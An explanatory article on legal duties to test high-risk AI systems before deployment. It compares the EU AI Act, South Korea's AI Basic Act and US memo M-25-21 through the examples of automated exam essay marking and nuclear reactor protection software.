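# Mandatory testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment

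## What is tested before deployment, and what the legal terms mean

Mandatory testing of high-risk AI systems is a legal duty to show, before a system goes into use, that it works well enough for a purpose in which errors could injure people or damage their prospects. An AI system is software that infers outputs such as scores, predictions or decisions from its inputs. It counts as high-risk if its maker's stated use for it appears on a legal list. The best-known such law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI across sectors instead of one field at a time (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*).

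*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives exam scoring and the safety components of critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Systems for these uses can fail in very different ways, which matters for testing. Software that marks essays can misjudge a few students in every thousand for years before anyone notices, while a nuclear reactor's protection system may sit idle for months and then have to work within seconds.

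### Essays in a school-leaving exam

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used AI to help mark its Literacy Writing assessment since 2025. The assessment is a co-requisite for NCEA, the country's school-leaving certificate. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, the agency adopted AI marking because schools wanted results early enough to help students before their next attempt, and in 2025 automated scoring and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks.

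The software scores two pieces of writing per student, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. It gives each piece four scores between 0 and 4, for accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), content, language and structure, and flags the piece if confidence in the score is low or the text raises a safety concern. According to Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, an evaluation that NZQA commissioned, human markers, who do not see the software's scores, mark every flagged script (about 5,500, a quarter of them blank in one round). They also mark up to 1,000 scripts to which the software gave the uncommon scores of 1 or 4, and about 10,000 that fall near the pass mark. Together these make up roughly 30% of all scripts, and the rest are released with the software's score.

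A one-point marking error changes little in the middle of the range, but at the pass mark a point too few means a fail and another attempt, and a point too many hides a literacy problem. In the first live run, in May 2025, NZQA focused its human marking near the pass mark, partly for this reason and partly because the software agreed less well with human markers there. Dong and Darr studied later rounds and found agreement near the pass mark high enough to suggest cutting back the human marking.

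Some American states rely more on automated scoring. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that software alone scored about 90% of the essays on New Jersey's state tests and high-school exit exams in 2025. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, according to its working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026).

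Rare errors can still harm the people they affect. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault in Massachusetts put wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 school districts. At that rate, a random check of 500 essays would find about one wrong score. In 2024 the Dallas school district sent 4,600 machine-scored tests back for human rescoring, and about 44% of them, roughly 2,000, came back with higher scores. Dallas chose which tests to send and paid $50 for each one that did not improve, so the 44% is not an estimate of the error rate among all tests.

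### A reactor's protection system

Electropedia's *protection system* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a reactor protection system as one that monitors the reactor and, on sensing an abnormal condition, automatically starts actions to prevent an unsafe one. The system takes in readings such as temperature and pressure and produces a trip signal, which causes the control rods to enter the core and shut the reactor down. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but normally no one has to act on the signal for the shutdown to happen. If the system misses a real fault, the plant loses one of its main defences against a release of radiation. If it trips unnecessarily, the plant stops producing power and its safety equipment is used without need.

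A conventional protection system is not AI, because it follows fixed rules and acts once a reading passes a set limit. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), distinguishes this kind of automation from AI-enabled autonomy, in which a system can respond to situations nobody programmed it to handle. The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. An unnoticed error in software that helps engineers maintain a safety system could do serious harm, but people have time to check the software's advice, which they may not have with an AI-optimised protection algorithm.

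Software with no safety role can still affect reactor safety. The regulators give the example of an AI system that uses turbine maintenance data to recommend skipping some maintenance jobs. If the advice is poor, the turbine trips more often, which also trips the reactor and places demands on the protection system that good maintenance would have avoided.

Nuclear plants have so far kept AI well away from the shutdown function. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that AI was offered for operations at nearly all of the 94 US reactors in 2026 and accepted at most of them. One of the products is NIVA, a virtual assistant whose release was covered in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Such tools mostly search records and speed up paperwork. The chief executive of NIVA's developer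 expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the United States, as Patel (2026) described in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. That is closer to the controls, but it still isn't the shutdown function. So of the two examples, only the essay marker has much of a track record as AI.

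### Models and systems, providers and deployers

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems, and a model is one part of a system. New Zealand's essay marker contains separate scoring models for the shorter and the longer text, a large language model that screens for off-topic scripts, and rules that decide which scripts go to a person. Dong and Darr point out that a student might write text to manipulate whether the screening model flags it. That weakness would remain even if the scoring models matched human markers perfectly. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review for NZQA, also shows the difference between a model and a system. It found the model accurate and consistent, and NZQA replied that it was still finalising the processes and governance for live use.

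The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Under the Act's terms, New Jersey would be a deployer and its contractor, Cambium Assessment, a provider. NZQA would be both, since it built its system with outside help and runs it itself. The distinction matters for testing because the provider knows how the software works, while the deployer knows the students or the plant.

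A provider also defines the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and the test evidence applies only to that purpose. Dong and Darr judged the New Zealand software fit for marking Literacy Writing, but wrote that it would need redesign, suitable training data and separate validation for any other assessment. This matters because NZQA has planned pilots of AI marking on selected end-of-year NCEA assessments.

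### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification checks whether the developers built the system to its specification. Validation checks whether the system does the job its users need, which it may fail to do even if it meets the specification exactly. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, an engineering guide that draws on NASA's handbook, distinguishes building the product correctly from building the right product. The US standards agency NIST uses an international definition that ties validation to a specific intended use.

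For the essay marker, verification would include checking that every text gets four scores in the permitted range and that every flagged script reaches a person. Validation is harder, because the scores have to reflect how well students write. The usual evidence is agreement with human markers. In the May 2026 round the software's score for each element matched the human score exactly in 79.6% of cases and came within one point in 99.8%. (NZQA had picked these scripts for human marking because they were risky or unusual, so the figures do not estimate performance on all scripts.)

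Williamson warns that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, and the New Zealand data illustrate this. When people marked the scripts, their scores for content, language and structure correlated at between 0.61 and 0.63, where 1 means that two scores always rank students in the same order. The software's rounded scores correlated at between 0.90 and 0.93. It was close to giving one general score three times, yet it still agreed well with the human markers. That may do little harm to a pass-or-fail decision, but a teacher using the separate scores to decide what a student should practise would learn less from them than it might seem.

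Engineers can verify that a conventional reactor protection system trips the reactor whenever a reading crosses its limit, because the rule is written down. To validate the system, they then check whether the limits are right and whether the trip comes early enough for the faults the plant could suffer. A component that learned its behaviour from data has no such written rule, so engineers have to rely more on trials with data not used in training.

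The AI Act uses "validation data" to mean data for evaluating and tuning a model during development, and "testing data" to mean data for an independent evaluation before release. These terms can mislead, because a provider who reports good results on validation data has not yet validated the system in the engineers' sense.

### How product-safety law works

Smuha calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". It follows the New Legislative Framework, a template that the EU already used for ordinary products.

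Under this template, legislators write essential requirements that describe the required results in general terms. For high-risk AI, these cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Standards bodies then write the technical detail, such as how to measure accuracy. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may also meet the requirements in some other way, but without this presumption.

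The provider next has to show that its product meets the requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. For some products the provider carries it out alone, and for others it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the work. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities investigate products already on sale, and faulty ones can be withdrawn or recalled. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the same sequence for AI and adds that a system must be assessed again after a substantial change.

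The CE mark is the provider's own indication that the product conforms, though buyers often mistake it for official approval. In many cases, no outside party has tested the product.

Physical products suit this template best because a laboratory can measure, for example, whether a toy sheds small parts. Exam software belongs to a group of systems that, as Smuha notes, mainly threaten fundamental rights, and it is less clear what measurement would show that a marking system treats students fairly. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Fry makes the more basic objection that nobody can calculate either for some AI technologies. This seems right for a new use with no history, but the objection is weaker for an essay-marking system with tens of thousands of scripts that people have also marked.

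### Tests, audits, impact assessments and certificates

A test runs the system and compares what it does with what it should do. Dong and Darr, for example, compared the software's scores on 32,406 responses with blind human marks. Tests can also use live cases before release. NZQA ran its current model in the background of the September 2025 assessment as a quality check, and first let it set marks in May 2026. The AI Act calls supervised trials of this sort "testing in real world conditions" and does not count them as putting the system on the market.

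An audit examines design, records and procedures, and the auditor might never run the software. ClearPoint's review of the New Zealand system's architecture, safeguards and documentation was largely an audit in this sense. Auditors still depend on testers, and one purpose of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, an international standard on testing AI systems, is to produce uniform test records for audits and regulatory submissions.

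An impact assessment sets out who could be harmed by a particular use of a system, and how. The AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, including public authorities, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using the system. An exam authority, for example, would have to consider what happens to a student who gets a wrong mark and how that student could challenge it, which accuracy figures don't show.

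A certificate is an assessor's statement that a system met stated requirements. It covers the version the assessor examined and is as reliable as the assessment behind it. A declaration of conformity looks similar, but the provider signs it.

### Four positions on who should test, and when

Governments and their critics disagree about how much testing should happen before release and who should do it. Some would require every high-risk system to pass a test before release, which would put the essay marker and the reactor software under the same general duty. Others would leave testing to sector regulators, since a nuclear inspectorate knows what a reactor needs and a body like Ofqual knows what marks are used for. Some want systems tested in each place they are used, and again after every major change, because they worry that software validated on one population of students or one plant's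 sensors will behave differently on another. Others would require less before release and focus on checking systems once they are running.

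## Which uses are named as high risk

All four camps need a way to tell which systems the testing duty covers. Governments mostly do this by listing uses. Of the two running examples, the EU's list covers exam marking but not reactor protection, while South Korea's covers both. The US federal rules apply only to AI that federal agencies use themselves, which leaves out most exams and most reactors.

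### Two routes in EU law

Article 6 of the AI Act makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

The other way a system can be high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only specified uses within each area count. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies. Essay-marking software isn't part of any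 regulated product, so it can be high-risk only through Annex III.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation document from May, gives the most detailed account of which uses count as high risk. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have adopted one.

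The duties have not started either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Commission, however, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A state exam board that already marks essays with software could therefore have until then to comply.

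Classification depends on the intended purpose, so providers make the first decision about their own systems. They cannot avoid the high-risk classification simply by writing "not for high-risk uses" in the terms of service. If the marketing presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose. Users can also take on a provider's duties. For example, a school could do so if it marked final exams with a general chatbot that its maker had clearly limited to other uses.

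### The four education uses

Point 3 of Annex III names four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

These apply from early childhood to adult education, in private institutions as well as public ones.

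Essay marking comes under "learning outcomes", a phrase the European Commission's draft reads more narrowly than its wording suggests. The draft includes only summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and excludes formative assessment, which helps students improve as they learn. Software that marks a quiz is high-risk if the mark counts towards a final grade. A tutoring program that adjusts the difficulty of exercises is not high-risk, and neither is an app that corrects a student's pronunciation.

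The same software can be high-risk or not, depending on how people use its output. One of the draft's examples is a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit. It is mainly meant to give students feedback, but it is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when deciding grades. A provider can't watch every teacher, so the classification depends heavily on how the provider instructs teachers to use the reports.

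Using AI to mark New Zealand's Literacy Writing assessment would clearly count as high risk, because students need to pass it for their school-leaving certificate. This would be true even though people also mark some of the scripts. The Commission holds that human involvement cannot take a use off the list, since it doesn't change what the system is for.

Among the other education uses, software that evaluates university applications is high-risk, and so is software that assigns pupils to schools by address, siblings and available places. A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements is not high-risk. A tool that recommends to a school whether students should take beginner or advanced classes is high-risk even though teachers can override it, but a tool that suggests courses directly to students is not, because the students make their own choice.

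Software that watches students for cheating during an online exam is high-risk, but software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism is not, because nobody monitors students while they write that work. This distinction is hard to defend in terms of harm, since a false accusation of plagiarism in coursework can hurt a student as much as a false accusation of cheating in an exam.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

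A system on the Annex III list can still escape. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

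The reasoning is that such systems do not materially influence a decision. The exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product route.

The European Commission gives examples from schools. A calculator that averages a student's grades for the year performs a procedural task, though a program that only computes a weighted average may not count as AI. A checker that finds ambiguous wording in an exam paper improves a teacher's finished work. Software that flags when a teacher suddenly starts giving low grades for similar work detects departures from a pattern, provided that a person investigates before any grade changes. Software that drafts questions to help a teacher judge whether a student is ready for a course does preparatory work.

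Software that marks essays seems to meet none of these conditions. Under the draft, scoring input data does not count as a narrow procedural task. Even software that only double-checks human scores, as New Zealand's did in September 2025, would have trouble meeting the condition on patterns. That condition lets software compare a decision with earlier ones, but not derive criteria from earlier decisions and use them to propose a new assessment, which is roughly what a model trained on human marks does.

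The Commission assesses parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, so a provider also can't avoid this by dividing the system into modules. The New Zealand system's filter for off-topic scripts might look preparatory on its own, but the Commission would assess it together with the rest of the system.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. School-assignment software profiles people, so it cannot use the exemption, and the Commission expects that this will often be true of AI systems used in education.

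One of the draft's examples seems to conflict with this and looks like a mistake. A human proctor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and uses an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the system because it improves a "previously completed human activity", namely the proctor's observation. But the system is evaluating one student's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling, and its report may well determine whether the school opens an investigation.

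Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before release and enter the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration requirement but shortened the form. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the reasoning, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Why the reactor falls outside

The critical-infrastructure part of Annex III covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission concludes that reactor protection is not listed anywhere in Annex III, even though nuclear plants supply electricity.

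The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, which are organisations that a member state has designated as providers of essential services. A recital in that directive excludes the nuclear-specific parts of power plants, because other treaties and EU laws cover them, but allows the parts that transmit electricity to be covered. The Commission therefore reads the AI Act as excluding safety components in nuclear energy production, while safety components in a plant's electricity equipment could be included.

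This could make AI that protects a plant's transformers high-risk, but not AI that protects its reactor. Components in between are harder to classify, and the draft gives no example of an electricity component in a nuclear plant. A turbine, for instance, generates electricity, but a turbine trip can also shut down the reactor.

The Commission points out that infrastructure AI outside Annex III may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, and mentions radio equipment, cableways, civil aviation and rail. This route probably doesn't cover reactor protection systems, which don't resemble any of these. Nuclear regulators assess reactor software under their own rules, but its exclusion from Annex III means that the list is no guide to which uses are the most dangerous.

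### What counts as a safety component

For infrastructure that the Act does cover, the European Commission treats AI as a safety component only if it performs at least one of six functions:

- detecting situations that could lead directly to physical harm or damage
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection that, if missed, could lead to such harm
- preventing harm, for example by stopping equipment from starting when it behaves abnormally
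- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

Software that only improves efficiency or gives information does not count, and neither does software used solely for cybersecurity.

The assessment should also take account of any backup that could prevent the harm. The Commission considers AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline to be outside the category, because it doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. This is reasonable for a single tool on a well-protected pipeline, but it has two weaknesses as a general rule. First, operators of dangerous equipment usually install several layers of protection, so the rule could exempt AI where the hazard is greatest. Second, a backup doesn't help if it fails together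 with the AI, which might happen if both read the same faulty sensor.

The draft is also inconsistent about warnings. One of its high-risk examples is an AI system that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that detects anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them, and another that warns the control centre of an outage so that staff can switch loads. The Commission says these two only add to the operator's options, but the same seems true of the first system. A provider with a grid-monitoring product would struggle to tell which description fits it.

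To count as high-risk, infrastructure AI must also be used by a designated critical entity, according to the Commission. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. The provider might not know which customers are critical entities, because operators are not required to reveal their status. The Commission answers that providers can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical entities can demand compliance in their contracts without explaining why. This may work commercially, but it fits awkwardly with the principle that the provider's stated purpose determines the classification before release.

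Legislators changed the underlying definition two months after the draft came out. A safety component had been a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept both criteria but specified that a part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, quality control or performance optimisation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

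The rule on dangerous failures could cover some systems that the draft guidelines exclude, such as software that forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and so the electricity supply, but it excludes the software because the link to harm is not direct. The test under the amended law is whether a failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the software's purpose. The Commission will need to specify in the final guidelines how direct the danger must be.

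### South Korea and the US federal government

Article 2 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as AI that could significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in one of the areas it lists. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, loan decisions, the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities, and the assessment of students in early childhood, primary and secondary education.

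Both running examples therefore fall under the same article, although the resulting duties are lighter than the EU's. The Korean list is narrower on education in one respect, because its entry on student assessment stops at secondary school, while the EU's categories also cover universities and adult education. The definition also has two parts, so a listed system qualifies only if it could seriously affect someone. A firm must judge this for its own system and can ask the science ministry to confirm its judgement.

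The closest US federal counterpart is M-25-21, a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It governs how federal agencies use AI and places no duties on states, school districts or private companies, so it does not cover New Jersey's essay scoring or privately owned reactors. The federal government could still use AI in either field, since the Defense Department runs schools for military families and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, operates nuclear plants.

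M-25-21 defines high-impact AI and lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Under the definition, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, and access to education is among the things the definition says such decisions can affect. The list includes the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure but no uses in education. If the military's schools used software to mark a final exam, the Defense Department would have to decide for itself whether a mark affects access to education strongly enough to trigger the testing duty.

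The memo's predecessor, M-24-10 of March 2024, had two lists, one for uses that affect safety and one for uses that affect rights. Nuclear reactors were on the safety list. The rights list had an education entry that covered detecting cheating, influencing admissions, monitoring students, projecting their progress and deciding their access to programmes or aid. Even that entry did not explicitly mention marking, but it would have made it harder to argue for exempting exam software.

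| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | US memo M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software that marks a school-leaving essay** | High-risk: it evaluates learning outcomes and the mark counts | Listed under student assessment; high-impact if it could significantly affect students' rights | Only if a federal agency uses it; not on the presumed list, so the agency applies the general definition |
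| **AI in a reactor's protection system** | Outside Annex III, because it is nuclear-specific | Listed under nuclear facilities; high-impact because a failure could endanger life | Only if a federal agency uses it; presumed high-impact as a safety-critical function |

### Too wide and too narrow

Critics object that a list of uses covers too many systems and also misses too many. Both objections can be true of the same list, because a system's use only roughly indicates how much harm it could do. The harm also depends on how often the system errs, how much each output matters and how easily someone can correct an error.

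The European Union conceded part of the criticism that its high-risk list is too wide when it redefined safety components, saying the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. The education category has the same problem, because it puts software that marks a quiz worth 2% of a course grade in the same class as software that decides who gets a school-leaving certificate. The list can also be criticized as too narrow, because it leaves out the plagiarism checker and the water company without a designation, though the people affected could suffer just as much as those the list protects.

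Defenders of lists can answer that the decision whether to test a new system has to be made before the test, when nobody knows its error rate but its provider knows what it is for. A list also tells a company its obligations before it starts building. The US definition by effect can cover uses that nobody foresaw, but it leaves each agency to judge its own software, and an agency in a hurry has a reason to decide that a use is not high-impact. The EU's exemption has the same weakness, because providers judge their own systems, although they have to register the result.

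The European Commission must review the list of uses in Annex III every year, and it can add uses, remove them or adjust the conditions for exemption without a new act of parliament. This only partly answers the complaint that the list is too narrow, because the Commission can add uses only within the existing eight areas. The annual review also would not bring in the reactor, which is missing because of a definition in another law. The complaint that the list is too broad is easier to address, at least for exam marking, where the Commission could exempt quizzes that barely affect a grade. For electricity grids, explaining why one anomaly detector is high-risk and another is not is more urgent.

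## The case for testing every high-risk system before release

The strictest of the four positions would keep every system built for a listed high-risk use off the market until someone has tested it. The EU has come closest to adopting this view. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for a future law, the European Commission concluded that "an objective, prior conformity assessment would be necessary" for high-risk uses, and that the assessment could include testing, inspection or certification. The Commission's legislative proposal of April 2021 made testing part of the provider's risk management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published AI regulation proposal includes testing requirements for "high-risk" AI systems*.

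The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, gives the fullest version of this argument. Laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer rights mostly work after the harm, when someone complains, so the Commission feared that a harmful system could violate many people's rights before any authority acted. Its case for acting earlier has five premises: some harms cannot be undone, the people affected often cannot see the error, a faulty system repeats its error on everyone it is used on, the provider can find faults most cheaply, and common rules keep the EU's single market open.

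The Commission never proposed to rely on tests alone. It compared checks before release, checks after release and a combination, and chose the combination. So did 62% of respondents to its consultation on the White Paper, while only 3% wanted checks after release alone. (The respondents were people and organisations who had chosen to take part, so this says little about the wider public.)

The Commission conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was "scarce" because nobody was collecting it systematically. Its case therefore rests more on how AI systems could fail than on how often they have failed, and its premises apply to some systems on the high-risk list more than others.

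### Harms that cannot be undone

The European Commission used ten criteria to decide which uses to call high-risk, including whether people could reverse the outcome and whether they had effective legal remedies. Testing a system before release makes more sense when the harm it could cause is harder to repair afterwards.

The case for testing before release applies almost perfectly to the software in a nuclear reactor's protection system. A release of radiation cannot be undone, and real emergencies are so rare that a serious flaw could go unnoticed for decades if operators relied on experience to find it. Hardly anyone disputes that such a system needs testing before use, whatever they think of a general AI law.

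A wrong exam mark is easier to put right. Dallas got about 2,000 scores raised by asking for human rescoring, and a New Zealand student who wrongly fails Literacy Writing can sit it again. The lasting harm depends largely on when the mark is corrected. A correction comes too late if a university has already filled its places, but an exam board could deal with this by speeding up appeals instead of testing the software more.

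Appeals rarely correct marks that are too high, though, because few students contest a pass. A student whose literacy problem the software missed may leave school without the help that a fail would have prompted.

### Errors that nobody sees

According to the European Commission, people who suffer discrimination by an AI system will most likely not know that one was used. Even if they do, they may be unable to establish the facts that a court needs. In its White Paper, the Commission added that enforcement authorities might also lack the means to verify how a decision came about.

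Students can see their own marks, but not whether a mark is part of a pattern. Suppose software marks 5% of second-language writers a point too low, against 2% of other students. Each affected student gets a slightly disappointing result, of the kind human markers also give, and no single appeal would reveal the difference between the groups. A test that compared the software with careful human marking on about 600 scripts from each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Finding patterns that individual appeals can't reveal is a better reason to test exam software than irreversibility is.

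The premise is weaker where someone is already checking for errors. NZQA's human markers may spot errors that students would miss, but they could still overlook a fault that mostly affected the scripts they don't mark.

People living near a reactor can't inspect its software, but the operator and the nuclear regulator can. They would notice an unnecessary shutdown at once. A fault that would prevent a necessary shutdown is much harder to notice because it has no visible effect until the plant needs to shut down, so engineers have to test for it.

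### One fault, many people

The European Commission accepted in the White Paper that human decisions are also biased, but was concerned that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, "without the social control mechanisms that govern human behaviour". A harsh examiner affects one pile of scripts, and a supervisor may notice the low marks, whereas software that undervalues a style of writing does so in every school that uses it. In New Jersey, where software alone scored about 90% of the essays, few students who wrote in that style would avoid a lower score.

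However, errors that software repeats are also easier to find and fix. A consistent error shows up in a test sample, and once the provider has corrected it, the software can rescore every script. Finding and correcting errors is much harder when a hundred tired examiners all make different ones. The European Commission, citing the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, says that well-designed AI could reduce the bias in human decisions. A fair test would therefore compare the software with the human marking it replaces, since comparing it only with an ideal marker could keep out a system that treats students better than human examiners do.

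Testing a system is more valuable when the system affects more people, but the cost stays much the same. A statewide marking system easily justifies a thorough test. The case is weaker for software that a small college uses to mark one course, but a rule for every high-risk system covers both. The Commission's criteria for listing a use as high-risk included how widespread the use is, but this criterion applies to the use as a whole, not to each product.

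A protection system serves a single reactor, but the plant's duplicate safety equipment may all run the same software. If it does, one flaw could make all of it fail in the same emergency, so it is more important to find the flaw before the system goes into use.

### Who can find the fault most cheaply

The European Commission's White Paper proposed that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. For faults that arise in development, this is usually the developer. In 2021, however, the Commission found that existing law on fundamental rights often did not cover the company that built a system, and instead placed most of the burden on the organisation using it, which might not understand how it worked.

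Testing exam-marking software seems more efficient when the provider does it. A provider that sells to 500 school districts can test its software once, and it has the training data and the staff to fix what it finds. If the districts did the testing, they would repeat much of the work 500 times, and most could do little about a fault except complain to the provider.

But the provider loses this advantage when a fault comes from local conditions, such as an essay topic missing from the training data or a plant's ageing sensors. The Commission acknowledged in the White Paper that developers may have less control over risks during use, and wrote that deployers should then carry the duty. The premise therefore supports testing by the provider but does not show that this testing is enough.

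Even when faults are cheap to find, a provider doesn't have much reason to look for them. It pays for the test and any delay to the launch, while students bear most of the harm from a fault the test misses. Advocates of mandatory testing see this as the reason for a legal duty to test, and it is equally a reason to be wary of letting providers test their own systems.

### One market

By early 2020, the European Commission noted, a German expert commission had called for five levels of AI regulation, Denmark had a prototype data-ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme. The Commission worried that companies would soon face different rules in each country, which would hurt small firms most. It also foresaw a race to the bottom, in which developers would move to the country with the lightest rules and serve the rest of the EU from there.

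This reasoning is prominent in the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles. In the text that Smuha reproduces, the first recital gives the law's purpose as improving the internal market, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes the internal market because the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of that market.

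An open market is a reason for common rules, but not for any particular rule. The market would be just as open if the EU had forbidden its members to require tests. Common rules also benefit exam software less than most products, because software trained for one country's exam will usually need new validation for another's. They don't benefit reactor protection systems at all, because the EU's list of high-risk systems leaves them out.

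Common rules also limit countries that want to be stricter. According to the first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. A government that wanted tougher tests for exam software than the EU requires might therefore have little power to impose them.

### Wrongly accused of cheating

In Britain, speech recognition software flagged people for suspected fraud in the English tests required for student visas. The European Commission cites a newspaper report that up to 7,000 people were wrongly deported as a result. Even a fraction of that upper estimate would be serious, because deportation can prevent a student from finishing a degree. It is also hard for someone to disprove a computer's judgement of their voice.

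A test before release could have measured how often the software wrongly flagged candidates. The provider would have needed recordings from candidates whose identity and honesty were beyond doubt, and would have counted how many the software flagged. Repeating the count for different accents and for poor recordings would have shown whether some groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

But the test could not have shown what share of the accused were innocent, because that also depends on how many people cheat, which the provider would have had to guess before release. Suppose 50,000 people take the exam and the software catches 90% of cheats but also flags 2% of honest candidates. If 10% of candidates cheat, it flags 4,500 cheats and 900 honest people, so one in six of the accused is innocent. If only 1% cheat, the same software flags 450 cheats and 990 honest people, so more than two-thirds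 of the accused are innocent.

A test of the software also could not have shown how officials would respond to a flag. A 2% error rate might be tolerable if a flag leads only to an interview and a second test, but not if officials treat the flag as proof. An impact assessment could have raised this question before anyone used the software.

An AI system can be accurate and still be faulty. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to identify people at risk of committing welfare fraud. The Commission reports that a court found that SyRI was opaque and unduly interfered with the private lives of everyone affected. An accuracy test could not have found this problem, because SyRI would have intruded on the privacy of innocent people even if it had never made a mistake.

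### Whether product-safety law can protect rights

Cases like SyRI motivate the main objection from legal scholars. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the law as a hybrid of two EU traditions, product safety and fundamental rights protection. They argue that the combination can fail if it doesn't account for the structural differences between the two. In an earlier version of the article, they warned that the Act might deliver too little of both.

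IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 post from an association of constitutional lawyers, contrasts product rules with rights such as non-discrimination. Product rules state in advance what a manufacturer must do, mostly in terms that are easy to measure. Courts determine what a right requires afterwards, by weighing the arguments and circumstances of individual cases.

Reactor protection fits the product model well, because engineers can specify how quickly the system must respond and then measure it. Exam marking fits only in part. Suppose a test shows that software gives dyslexic students lower marks for spelling than other students. The gap is easy to measure, but whether it is unfair depends on what the exam is for and what allowances those students should get. The lower marks may be appropriate if the exam is meant to certify spelling, but they may be discriminatory if spelling is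 incidental. A technical standard can specify how the provider should measure the gap, but it can't settle for every exam whether the gap is unfair.

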